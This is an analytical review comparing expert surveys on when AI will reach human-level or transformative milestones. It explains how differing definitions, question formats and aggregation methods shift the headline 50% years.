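# Comparing expert surveys on AI timelines that name and define their milestones differently

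## What AI timeline surveys ask and what their headline years mean

An AI timeline survey asks people who know the field when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, usually a high one, such as being able to do most human jobs or every task. The organisers then summarise the answers as the year by which AI has a 50% chance of having reached that level. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven computer scientists about computing with intelligence "at adult human level", and their median answer was fifty years away, in 2022. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research project AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, contains twenty such surveys. Twelve of them gave 50% years, which range from 2035 to 2074.

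People quote the year because it is short and seems to carry the authority of a whole profession. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the answers of 2,778 AI researchers, VentureBeat ran a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. More than two years later, a review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still cited the survey's year, 2047, as "a median estimate". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods defends collecting such forecasts on the grounds that anyone deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology relies on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own unstated guess. The FAQ also concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and asks readers to treat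 them as rough estimates.

### The parts of a question

A survey date is the answer to a question with four parts that matter here: a label, a definition, a set of conditions and an answer format. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an early and much-cited example, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe an online questionnaire that they sent to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. Their label was "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a system that can handle "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". As a condition, they told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Respondents answered by picking a year between 2012 and 5000 for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) or ticking a box marked "never".

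Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Müller and Bostrom coined a new label because they thought existing terms, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", would tie the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. Other survey teams then adopted the term but defined it differently. AI Impacts counts at least three surveys that use the abbreviation HLMI with different definitions, and the H stands for "high" in some and "human" in others. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues made Müller and Bostrom's wording stricter by requiring HLMI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They noted that surveys with a less demanding definition of HLMI should, all else being equal, produce earlier dates.

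Conditions are easier to overlook, since people tend to omit them when quoting the result. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to leave out the possibility of a great war, so someone who thinks one might set science back by decades can still answer 2040. Kruel, who interviewed researchers in 2011 and 2012, asked them to assume beneficial political and economic development as well as no global catastrophe. Grace and her co-authors asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a machine able to do a job counts even if nobody buys one. They also told respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

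Surveys also differ in the form of answer they request. Müller and Bostrom used what Grace and her co-authors call the fixed-probabilities format, in which respondents give a year for each probability listed in the survey. In the fixed-years format, respondents instead give the probability that the milestone (the event whose date the survey asks about) will arrive within, say, 10, 25 or 50 years. The two formats are logically equivalent, since both give points on the same curve of probability against time. Grace and her co-authors used both in 2016 and found that respondents did not treat them as equivalent in any of the prediction questions. The researchers knew of no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

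Some surveys use neither and instead ask participants to choose among bands of years. At AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006, participants were asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 50 were "more than 50 years" and another 50 were "never". The news site Cybernews also used bands in October 2026, in a small survey of 103 researchers that the Romanian site Playtech.ro reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In that survey, 22.3% of respondents answered that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities that AGI will arrive by a given date. The middle respondent is in the three-to-five-year band but may think that date nearly certain or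 only slightly likelier than the alternatives, so the answers don't give a year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

### The 50% year

In a forecast, the 50% year is the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. Someone whose 50% year is 2047 thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by then. The 50% year is one point on the forecast's probability curve and need not be the most likely year of arrival.

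The rest of the curve can be very lopsided, which the headline year alone doesn't show. In the 2023 survey behind the VentureBeat headline, the forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts puts the 90% point at 2186. The forecast therefore takes 20 years to go from 10% to 50%, and another 139 to reach 90%.

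Writers also switch between giving the forecast year and giving its distance from the survey, and the choice can make the same change look large or small. The announcement *2022 AI expert survey results* described the forecast for HLMI as having become about eight years shorter since 2016. The distance did fall by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast year moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059.

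### Two things called "the median"

Suppose three researchers answer a survey, and their 50% years are 2035, 2045 and 2100. One way to summarise their answers is to take the median, 2045, which is the middle respondent's 50% year.

The other way is to average the probabilities that the three researchers assign to arrival by each calendar year. A curve built this way from many respondents' answers is called an aggregate curve. By 2045 the three probabilities might be 70%, 50% and 12%, which average 44%. By 2055 they might be 78%, 60% and 15%, which average 51%. The aggregate curve then crosses 50% in about 2054, nine years after the middle respondent's year, even though the researchers' opinions are the same in both calculations. The aggregate curve can also cross 50% before the middle respondent's year, for instance when a minority is very confident of an early date and pulls the average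 up.

Both numbers are called medians, but they are calculated differently. Of the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey who named a year, half named one earlier than 2040 and half a later one. Grace and colleagues, in their 2017 paper, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the point where the average reached 50%, which was 45 years ahead, in 2061. They also use "median" for figures read off this combined curve. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which reports another expert survey, notes that Müller and Bostrom collected probabilities but summarised them only with descriptive statistics, whereas Grace and her co-authors treated the answers as distributions.

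The 2017 paper seems to contain both figures for the same question, 2061 and 2057. It gives 2057 when comparing its respondents with those in Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), where the median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. It doesn't explain why it uses a different year there, but a footnote refers to a difference in medians, so 2057 is presumably the middle respondent's year. The four-year gap is small, but it shows that a headline year can shift without any change in the answers.

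The mean of all the years given in Müller and Bostrom's data is 2081, forty-one years later than the median, because nobody could answer earlier than 2012 but answers could run as late as 5000. The median of 2040 pools four groups whose own medians were 2040 (participants in two conferences on AGI and its impacts), 2048 (a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI), 2050 (the Greek AI association) and 2050 (the hundred most-cited authors in the field). AI Impacts' list attributes the pooled 2040 to the hundred most-cited authors, which makes their median for HLMI ten years too early.

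### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The 2016 survey by Grace and her co-authors was the first in a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The series matters more than any single result because it puts nearly the same questions to the same sort of people each time and randomly assigns versions of some questions.

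AI Impacts writes individually to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it used the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The invitation describes the topic only vaguely (in 2023, as "the future of AI progress") so that strong views on AI risk have less effect on who takes part. Respondents are paid. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016 (a 21% response rate), 738 in 2022 (17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%).

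The repeated questions ask when HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL, when all occupations are fully automatable) will arrive, when AI will be able to do a few dozen narrower tasks, how likely explosive progress is afterwards, and how good or bad the outcome would be. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. This makes the series a better guide to changes of opinion than unrelated surveys would be, but an imperfect one, because the largest shift in the HLMI date, from about 2060 to 2047, came in the same wave for which AI Impacts tripled the number of venues.

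No respondent sees every question. AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, and each person gets either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format throughout. A headline year is therefore based on fewer people's answers than the size of the survey suggests. For human-level AI, AI Impacts lists 461 participants in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. Random assignment also turns parts of the survey into an experiment. If two randomly chosen groups get different wordings and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the likely cause.

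The fourth and newest ESPAI wave records opinions from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026, an unusually long delay, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The 50% year for HLMI was 2042. Portfolio.hu lists that year alongside those from earlier waves, so it is presumably also a point on an aggregate curve. The survey covers people who publish at the six venues, and the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less there.

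### Five headline years

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues (2022) report on a survey from late 2019, for which they also went back to people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. They asked about human-level machine intelligence, which they define as able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do. The most recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions in waves. The Institute published the AGI results of the eighth wave in June 2026, in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. It reports separate results for superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

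| Survey | Label | Dates of survey | Respondents | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (history) | High-level machine intelligence | Nov 2012 – May 2013 | 170, from four groups | 2040 (middle respondent) |
| ESPAI 2016, Grace and colleagues (history) | High-level machine intelligence | May – June 2016 | 352 | 2061 (aggregate curve) |
| Zhang and colleagues (history) | Human-level machine intelligence | Late 2019 | 296 | 2060 (aggregate) |
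| ESPAI 2024, AI Impacts | High-level machine intelligence | Dec 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 (presumably aggregate curve) |
| LEAP, wave 8 | AGI | Apr – May 2026 | Expert panel | 2050 (if AGI arrives before 2100) |

The first three rows record what people thought before the systems of the past several years existed, so citing them as current expert opinion would be misleading.

The years in the last column, which go from 2040 to 2061 and back to 2042, don't form a single series, because the surveys defined their milestones differently and asked different people. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 was for machines that match a typical human in most professions, while ESPAI's 2042 is for machines that beat human workers at every task, and do it more cheaply. As Walsh points out, only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from the list of most-cited AI authors, while 72 came from the AGI conferences,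 whose participants might well lean towards early dates.

Unlike the other four figures, LEAP's 2050 is conditional. It is the median year assuming that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert on the panel gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly, so a 50% year without the assumption would fall later. That widens the gap with ESPAI's 2042, even though LEAP's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical and in that respect looks like the easier milestone.

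The spread in the table may reflect disagreement about AI, but it may also come from asking different questions of different people at different times. The 2024 ESPAI gives a hint of how much the question can matter. It surveyed one pool of researchers in a single month, and the 50% year was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. That gap of 56 years is larger than any between the table's five years, which lie at most 21 years apart. According to Portfolio.hu, the survey team suspects that the definitions and the form of the questions account for part of the gap, but doesn't know why it is so large.

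## What the milestone definitions require

Most milestones in AI timeline surveys require that machines can do some part of human work as well as, or better than, some group of humans. The definitions differ in how large the part is, who the humans are, what the machines may cost, whether manual work counts, whether one system has to do everything, and whether anyone has to be using the machines. Transformative AI (TAI) is the exception, since most people who use the term define it by its effect on society.

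### The wordings

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI by behaviour, as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", because they doubted that intelligence has a single scale. They also avoided the phrase "human-level" because they thought it was elusive and likely to put some respondents off.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the first ESPAI question as much like theirs, but with "a refined definition" requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts kept this stricter definition for the next two waves. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the questionnaire as respondents saw it, defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. FAOL is reached when all occupations are fully automatable,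 so that for any of them "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply".

Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues gave the researchers they newly recruited in 2019 a more exact definition than "every or almost every task". Machines had to be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks" of economic relevance, meaning more than 90% of them, "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The tasks are those listed in O\*NET, a database of what American occupations involve.

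The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* defines LEAP's AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in "every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

In March 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence instead. His definition, which Walsh quotes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, from dealing with people to original scientific work.

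TAI has at least three definitions. RAND's review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Convergence Analysis requires only that the AI be "capable enough to bring about a societal transformation" on that scale. *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines TAI as AI that transforms society "by replacing humans for a large portion" of economically useful work, where a large portion means half or more.

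| Milestone | Share of work | Human comparator | Cost limit | Physical work | One system or many | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Typical human | None | Not excluded | One, read literally | Machines have the ability |
| HLMI, ESPAI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | Included | Many allowed | Machines have the ability |
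| FAOL, ESPAI | All occupations | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | Included | Many allowed | Such machines could be built |
| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues | Over 90% of O\*NET tasks | Median person paid for the task in 2019 | None | Included | Many together | Machines have the ability |
| AGI, LEAP | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Five times human labor | Excluded | One | The system is on the market |
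| Superintelligence, Etzioni | Practically every field | Best human brains, by a wide margin | None | Not mentioned | One | The intellect exists |
| TAI, Karnofsky | None stated | None | None | Not mentioned | Either | Society changes |
| TAI, Convergence Analysis | None stated | None | None | Not mentioned | Either | AI could change society |
| TAI, *Forecasting Transformative AI* | At least half of useful work | None stated | None | Not excluded | Either | AI replaces humans |

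### How much work, and how to count it

"Most" can mean anything from just over half to nearly all. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify how many they meant, and whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. An AI that did only jobs like driving and shop work, which employ many people, could cover the jobs of a large share of workers but very few professions.

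Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues set the threshold for "almost all" tasks at 90%, but this doesn't determine how many occupations machines can do completely. Suppose an economy has ten occupations of ten tasks each, and machines can do 91 of the 100 tasks, which passes the threshold. If the nine remaining tasks all belong to one occupation, machines can do the other nine occupations completely, but if they are spread across nine occupations, machines can do only one completely.

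LEAP also uses a 90% threshold, but applies it within every occupation it covers. An AI that could do only one of an accountant's ten tasks but was good at everything else would fail LEAP's test but could pass the 2019 survey's.

ESPAI has no such allowance. HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation, so a respondent who thinks that one job will resist automation for a century has to give a late date for FAOL, even if they expect machines to take over nearly all the others soon. *Forecasting Transformative AI* used three cut-offs instead of one, asking about 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and its respondents gave later dates for the larger shares.

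### Better than whom, and at what price

Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" could mean a person picked at random or a typical member of the profession. For surgery, the first standard is very low, since most people cannot remove an appendix, and the second is much higher. They presumably meant the second, but one of their experts complained of being unable to say what a typical human was, and answered the survey only after some persuasion. The wording "the median human paid to do that task" removes this ambiguity.

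ESPAI's definition refers to "human workers", but AI Impacts doesn't specify whether machines must beat average workers or the best ones. HLMI's standard is higher than LEAP's 90th percentile if it means the best workers, and lower if it means average ones. LEAP's own comparator also varies, because a footnote to the published results shortens the definition to a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the top is harder than reaching the 90th percentile, which a tenth of professionals do, and the footnote also leaves out the cost limit. The full definition is the safer one to quote with LEAP's date.

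The 2019 survey and LEAP also compare machines with humans as they performed in a set year, 2019 and 2025 respectively. An undated standard such as ESPAI's rises if AI tools make workers better at their jobs, so machines would have to beat lawyers, for example, who already use AI.

A system can meet one survey's milestone but not another's because of its cost. Suppose an AI does legal work better than nearly all lawyers but costs three times as much to run as a lawyer costs to employ. It would be within the cost limit for AGI in LEAP but over the limit for HLMI in ESPAI. The definitions in Müller and Bostrom, in Etzioni, and in Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues set no cost limit.

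### Manual work and the number of systems

Of these surveys, only LEAP explicitly excludes physical work. ESPAI includes it, since truck driver and surgeon are two of the four occupations that AI Impacts asks about on the way to FAOL. Someone who expects software to improve quickly and robots slowly could therefore consistently give an early date for LEAP's AGI and late dates for both ESPAI milestones. It is unclear whether Etzioni's wording requires manual skill, because a system might be much smarter than a plumber without being able to do a plumber's physical work.

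A less obvious difference is whether the milestone requires a single system. *Forecasting Transformative AI* separates narrow systems, each built for one task or class of tasks, from a "broadly capable" system, a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of them. It asks about both because a society could automate most of its work with thousands of specialised programs without ever building a broadly capable one. The word "collectively" in the 2019 survey allows for this, and ESPAI's plural "machines" seems to as well. Müller and Bostrom's definition, read literally, describes one machine intelligence that can do most professions, and LEAP's describes one system.

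### Ability, availability and social effect

RAND's review distinguishes three stages that AGI forecasts often conflate. First, a system with the required ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products. Finally, it begins to have measurable effects on things like productivity, employment or security. The gaps between these stages can be long. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. RAND notes that AI may spread much faster, because companies can distribute software almost instantly. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

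Most survey milestones belong to the first stage. LEAP's milestone goes slightly further because the system has to be on sale, though nobody has to buy it. Despite its name, FAOL is also about ability, because AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". RAND's summary incorrectly describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

ESPAI leaves some doubt about what feasibility means. The questionnaire asks when HLMI will exist, whereas FAOL requires only that the machines could be built. For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, get AI to do it in less than a year. It gives no such time limit for HLMI or FAOL.

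TAI can belong to any of the three stages, depending on the definition. Karnofsky's definition requires that the change happen. Convergence Analysis states explicitly that TAI in a laboratory would count as TAI before it had changed anything, and that the transformation would come only with adoption. *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines the term by the replacement of humans, but its questionnaire never used the term. The questionnaire instead asked when it would be feasible for AI to complete given percentages of human tasks at or above the level of a typical human. The paper's dates are therefore for ability, but a reader who knows only the title and the definition could easily take them for dates by which AI has actually replaced people.

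### Labels that cover several definitions

HLMI is the most confusing label because surveys use it for different milestones. Walsh's 2017 survey used the abbreviation with Müller and Bostrom's wording, a year after ESPAI had begun using it with the stricter one. Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues use it for two milestones in one paper. Their newly recruited respondents answered the question about 90% of tasks, while 49 people who had taken the 2016 ESPAI answered its original question again so that the researchers could compare their old and new answers. The 50% years were 2060 for the new respondents and 2076 for the returning ones. The paper specifies "human-level" or "high-level" when it compares the two, but both are shortened to "HLMI", so a reader who sees only the abbreviation and a year can't tell which milestone is meant.

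RAND's review applies Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to ESPAI's results. Its summary correctly describes HLMI in ESPAI as machines outperforming humans at every task. A later chapter gives Müller and Bostrom's definition and calls it common in expert surveys. The chapter on forecasting methods then reports the gap between ESPAI's dates for HLMI and FAOL, which was 69 years in the 2023 wave, but it words the HLMI question as "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a question no ESPAI respondent in that wave answered.

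The slip makes the gap look less puzzling than it is. If one group had dated the automation of most professions and another the automation of all professions, a later date for all would be unsurprising, and the only question would be whether 69 years was too much. In ESPAI's actual wording, the two milestones are so close that the gap is hard to explain. RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the review and that its researchers had to correct drafts that "conflated distinct concepts", and they may have missed this passage.

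AGI is no better defined. RAND's list of meanings includes the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI does "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. It also includes a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to measure AI against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as memory and reasoning. LEAP's definition is much stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because the system has to beat strong professionals in every occupation the definition covers, but looser in another, because the system doesn't have to do any physical work.

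### Entailment

One milestone entails another if the first cannot have arrived without the second. Müller and Bostrom, for example, asked about HLMI and then asked how soon afterwards there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". A machine that does this can also carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, so superintelligence entails HLMI under their definitions.

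Suppose milestone A entails milestone B. Every possible future in which A has arrived by some year is then also a future in which B has arrived by that year, so A cannot be the more probable of the two:

P(A by year t) ≤ P(B by year t)

Someone who gives Müller and Bostrom's HLMI a 30% chance by 2040 cannot coherently give their superintelligence 35% by 2040. If reaching milestone A requires reaching milestone B, then B must be at least as likely as A by any given year. A's 50% year can therefore be the same as B's but not earlier. The same is true of the 10% and 90% years.

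Sometimes A makes B very likely without strictly entailing it. Müller and Bostrom, for instance, thought that HLMI in their sense "very likely implies" the ability to pass a classic Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The rule then needs a correction:

P(A by year t) ≤ P(B by year t) + P(A but not B by year t)

If a forecaster thinks there is at most a 5% chance that HLMI will exist by 2040 but no machine will be able to pass the test by then, their probability for HLMI by 2040 can be at most five percentage points higher than their probability for a machine that passes the test by 2040.

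Entailment fixes the order of two dates but not the distance between them, so a coherent forecaster can put A in the same year as B or two centuries later. The order holds only if the same forecaster gives both dates under the same conditions. In 2017, Walsh's AI experts gave 2061 for most professions, and in 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave 2047 for every task. The harder milestone has the earlier date, but this isn't incoherent because different people answered the two surveys.

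Such a reversal can still be informative, because if one survey gives an earlier date for a harder milestone than another gives for an easier one, the difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. Convergence Analysis applies this reasoning to ESPAI's date of 2047. A 2018 survey had given 2068 for 99% of paid tasks, and a 2019 survey had given 2060 for more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Those milestones were slightly easier than ESPAI's, so the differences in definition, if anything, make the shift towards earlier dates look smaller than it was. This doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, since the surveys also differed in whom they asked and how.

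Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues used the same logic for narrower milestones. The 2016 ESPAI had asked when AI would be able to do things like write a bestselling novel. The 2019 survey asked when AI would have done them and someone would have made the result public. This is a harder milestone, because AI has to be able to do something before it does it. Yet the 2019 dates were earlier for 13 of 18 milestones, and the bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The researchers write that where the harder version has the earlier date, "we can be certain that researcher beliefs have changed". That claim is too strong for two different samples with an average of 36.5 forecasts per milestone, and the paper's significance tests gave mixed results.

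### Which milestones entail which

The five scenarios in *Forecasting Transformative AI* are the easiest to put in order because they differ only in the share of human tasks AI can do and whether one system or a collection of systems does them. AI that can do 99% of human tasks can also do 90%, and AI that can do 90% can also do 50%. If one broadly capable system can do 99%, AI systems collectively can too. But a single system that can do 90% could come before or after a collection of narrow systems that can do 99%.

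Milestones from different surveys rarely fit together so neatly. In the table below, "neither" means that either milestone could arrive without the other.

| Pair of milestones | Which entails which | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL | HLMI entails FAOL | Doing all the tasks in an occupation has to amount to doing the occupation |
| ESPAI's HLMI and the 2019 survey's human-level machine intelligence | ESPAI's entails the 2019 survey's | Beating "human workers" has to include beating the median paid worker of 2019 |
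| ESPAI's HLMI and Müller and Bostrom's | ESPAI's entails Müller and Bostrom's | Several machines together have to count as one machine intelligence |
| The 2019 survey's milestone and Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Neither | Missing tasks may be spread over most professions |
| ESPAI's HLMI and LEAP's AGI | Neither | HLMI may not be on sale, and AGI may lack physical skills |
| ESPAI's HLMI and Etzioni's superintelligence | Neither | HLMI need not be one brilliant intellect, and the intellect may be expensive or lack a body |
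| ESPAI's HLMI and Karnofsky's TAI | Neither | People may not use HLMI, and less capable AI may transform society |

*Forecasting Transformative AI* calls ESPAI's questions about HLMI and FAOL logically equivalent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* more cautiously says that if an occupation is a complex task, or consists of tasks, then HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that FAOL is close. The cautious version is better supported because FAOL may not imply HLMI. "Every task" could include things that nobody does for a living, and machines that could be built for every occupation might not exist yet. On either view, FAOL is no harder than HLMI, so a coherent forecaster who makes the same assumptions for both should not date FAOL later. Yet ESPAI's 50% year for FAOL is decades after its 50% year for HLMI.

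On ability alone, ESPAI's HLMI is a harder milestone than LEAP's AGI as long as "human workers" includes the best ones, because HLMI adds physical work, covers every task and has to be cheaper than people. The overall order is uncertain only because LEAP also requires the AI to be a single system and on the market. A forecaster who expects companies to sell such a system soon after they can build it should therefore not date AGI much later than HLMI. The definitions don't guarantee this, since it depends on a judgement about how companies behave.

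Even an approximate order is hard to defend once TAI is included. Convergence Analysis argues that HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, is strong enough to count as TAI. This is plausible under Convergence Analysis's own definition of TAI, which only requires AI to be capable of transforming society. The argument does not apply to Karnofsky's definition, which requires the transformation to happen. HLMI could exist for years before the transformation if governments forbade the use of machines that can do every job, or if companies took decades to reorganise around them. TAI could also arrive before HLMI if AI automated most research and sped up economic growth enormously while robots still could not install the wiring in a house, which is one of the tasks on ESPAI's list.

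*Forecasting Transformative AI* claims that its concept of TAI includes AGI and HLMI, but its definition requires AI to replace humans in half of all useful work. Machines could be able to do that work without having replaced anyone. Replacement also doesn't strictly require human-level ability, because a company can replace its staff with a machine that does the job worse if the machine is cheap enough.

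## How far dates move when the same people are asked about several milestones

Entailment gives only the order of two dates. The most direct way to find the distance between them is to ask the same people about both milestones at the same time, so that a difference can't come from a change of respondents or from news that broke between surveys. ESPAI doesn't allow this comparison for its two main milestones, because AI Impacts put the HLMI and FAOL questions to different respondents, but a few other studies do. The expert surveys among them date from 2009 to early 2023, so their forecasts are out of date, and this section is concerned with the gaps between the forecast years.

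### Raising the share of tasks

For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues at Auburn University approached randomly chosen attendees of ICML, IJCAI and HLAI, a joint conference on human-level AI, in the summer of 2018. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from HLAI.

For each of the survey's five scenarios, respondents estimated the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do the stated share of paid human tasks. The team distinguished tasks from jobs because an AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer. The table shows the 50% answers, in years from 2018.

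| What AI can do | Middle respondent | Aggregate curve | Respondents answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, all systems together | 10 | 11.6 | 5 |
| 90% of tasks, all systems together | 25 | 24.8 | 6 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 32.5 | 33.2 | 8 |
| 99% of tasks, all systems together | 50 | 50.4 | 15 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 50 | 56.5 | 15 |

Raising the threshold from 50% of all tasks to 90% moves the median date back 15 years, from 2028 to 2043. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 25 years, although that increase is only nine percentage points, compared with 40 for the first.

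The pattern looks more regular when measured by the share of tasks AI still can't do, which falls from 50% to 10% and then to 1%. On the survey's dates, that share halves about every six and a half years in the first step and every seven and a half in the second. At the slower pace, going from 99% of tasks AI can do to 99.9% would take another 25 years. Nobody in the survey answered a question about 99.9%, and three points are too few for a reliable extrapolation, but the arithmetic suggests why a definition that includes "every" or "all" can produce such late dates.

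Requiring a single system moves the dates less. It adds seven and a half years at the 90% threshold. At 99%, it adds six years on the aggregate curve and none for the median respondent.

The choice of scenario and statistic also explains why reviewers give different dates for this survey. Convergence Analysis gives 2068, based on the median answer of 50 years, while AI Impacts lists 2074, based on the aggregate curve for one system doing 99% of tasks. Neither is a mistake, but someone who thinks automating half of all paid work is transformative enough could cite 2028 from the same 164 people.

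The table probably somewhat understates the distance between the easy and hard milestones. Gruetzemacher's team could not fit a curve to an answer of "never", so they dropped those answers, which removed 15 people from the 99% scenarios but only five from the 50% scenario. The people dropped were the ones who thought the hardest milestones were furthest away.

The order of the questions may matter too. Respondents saw the 50% threshold first, then 90%, then 99%, on successive pages. Someone who has just written "10 years" for half of all tasks will naturally write a bigger number on the next page. The layout helps people keep their answers in a coherent order, but it may also prompt them to space the answers out. The middle answers of 10, 25 and 50 years are all round numbers, which could be a sign of this. The survey can't show whether people who saw only the 99% question would also have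 answered 50 years.

Even with this help, the means are in the wrong order. Respondents' 50% answers for the automation of 90% of tasks average 65 years for all systems together and 61 years for a single system, but a coherent group can't give the single system the earlier date. A few extremely late answers probably caused this. Two more people answered "never" for the single system than for the collection, so they may have added a very late date to the collection's average and nothing to the single system's. Such answers barely affect the medians, which are in the right order.

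The survey also allows a rough check of how much the form of the question matters when the milestone stays the same. Before giving any dates, respondents estimated the share of tasks that AI could feasibly do, with medians of 21.5% at the time of the survey, 40% five years later and 60% ten years later. Interpolating between the last two figures puts the 50% threshold seven or eight years ahead, compared with ten years when the same people gave a date for it directly. This difference is much smaller than the differences between thresholds.

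### Milestones of different kinds

Unlike shares of tasks, most milestones don't lie on a single scale. In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010) asked 21 participants in AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science and going beyond the human level. Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI research.

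Müller and Bostrom report 50% years of 2030 for the third-grade milestone, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also gives 2045 for superhuman AI. The earliest and latest milestones are therefore fifteen years apart. AI Impacts' list of surveys uses the Turing test as the survey's version of human-level AI. That choice is reasonable, but the entry would be ten years earlier with the third-grade milestone and five years later with Nobel-quality science. Funding made less difference than the milestone did, since asking participants to imagine a huge increase in it changed their predictions by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014).

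The median dates put the third-grade milestone first, then the Turing test, then Nobel-quality science, but the participants didn't agree on that order. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel write in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) that experts "strongly disagree with each other" on the timing and order of key milestones. Nearly everyone put superhuman AI last or level with another milestone, but they disagreed about the order of the others. One participant expected Nobel-quality science before the Turing test, because a machine trying to pass for human has to hide its superior abilities. Another made a similar point about having to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third thought the third-grade milestone might come first because progress in language processing could get a machine through the exam without making it as intelligent as a child.

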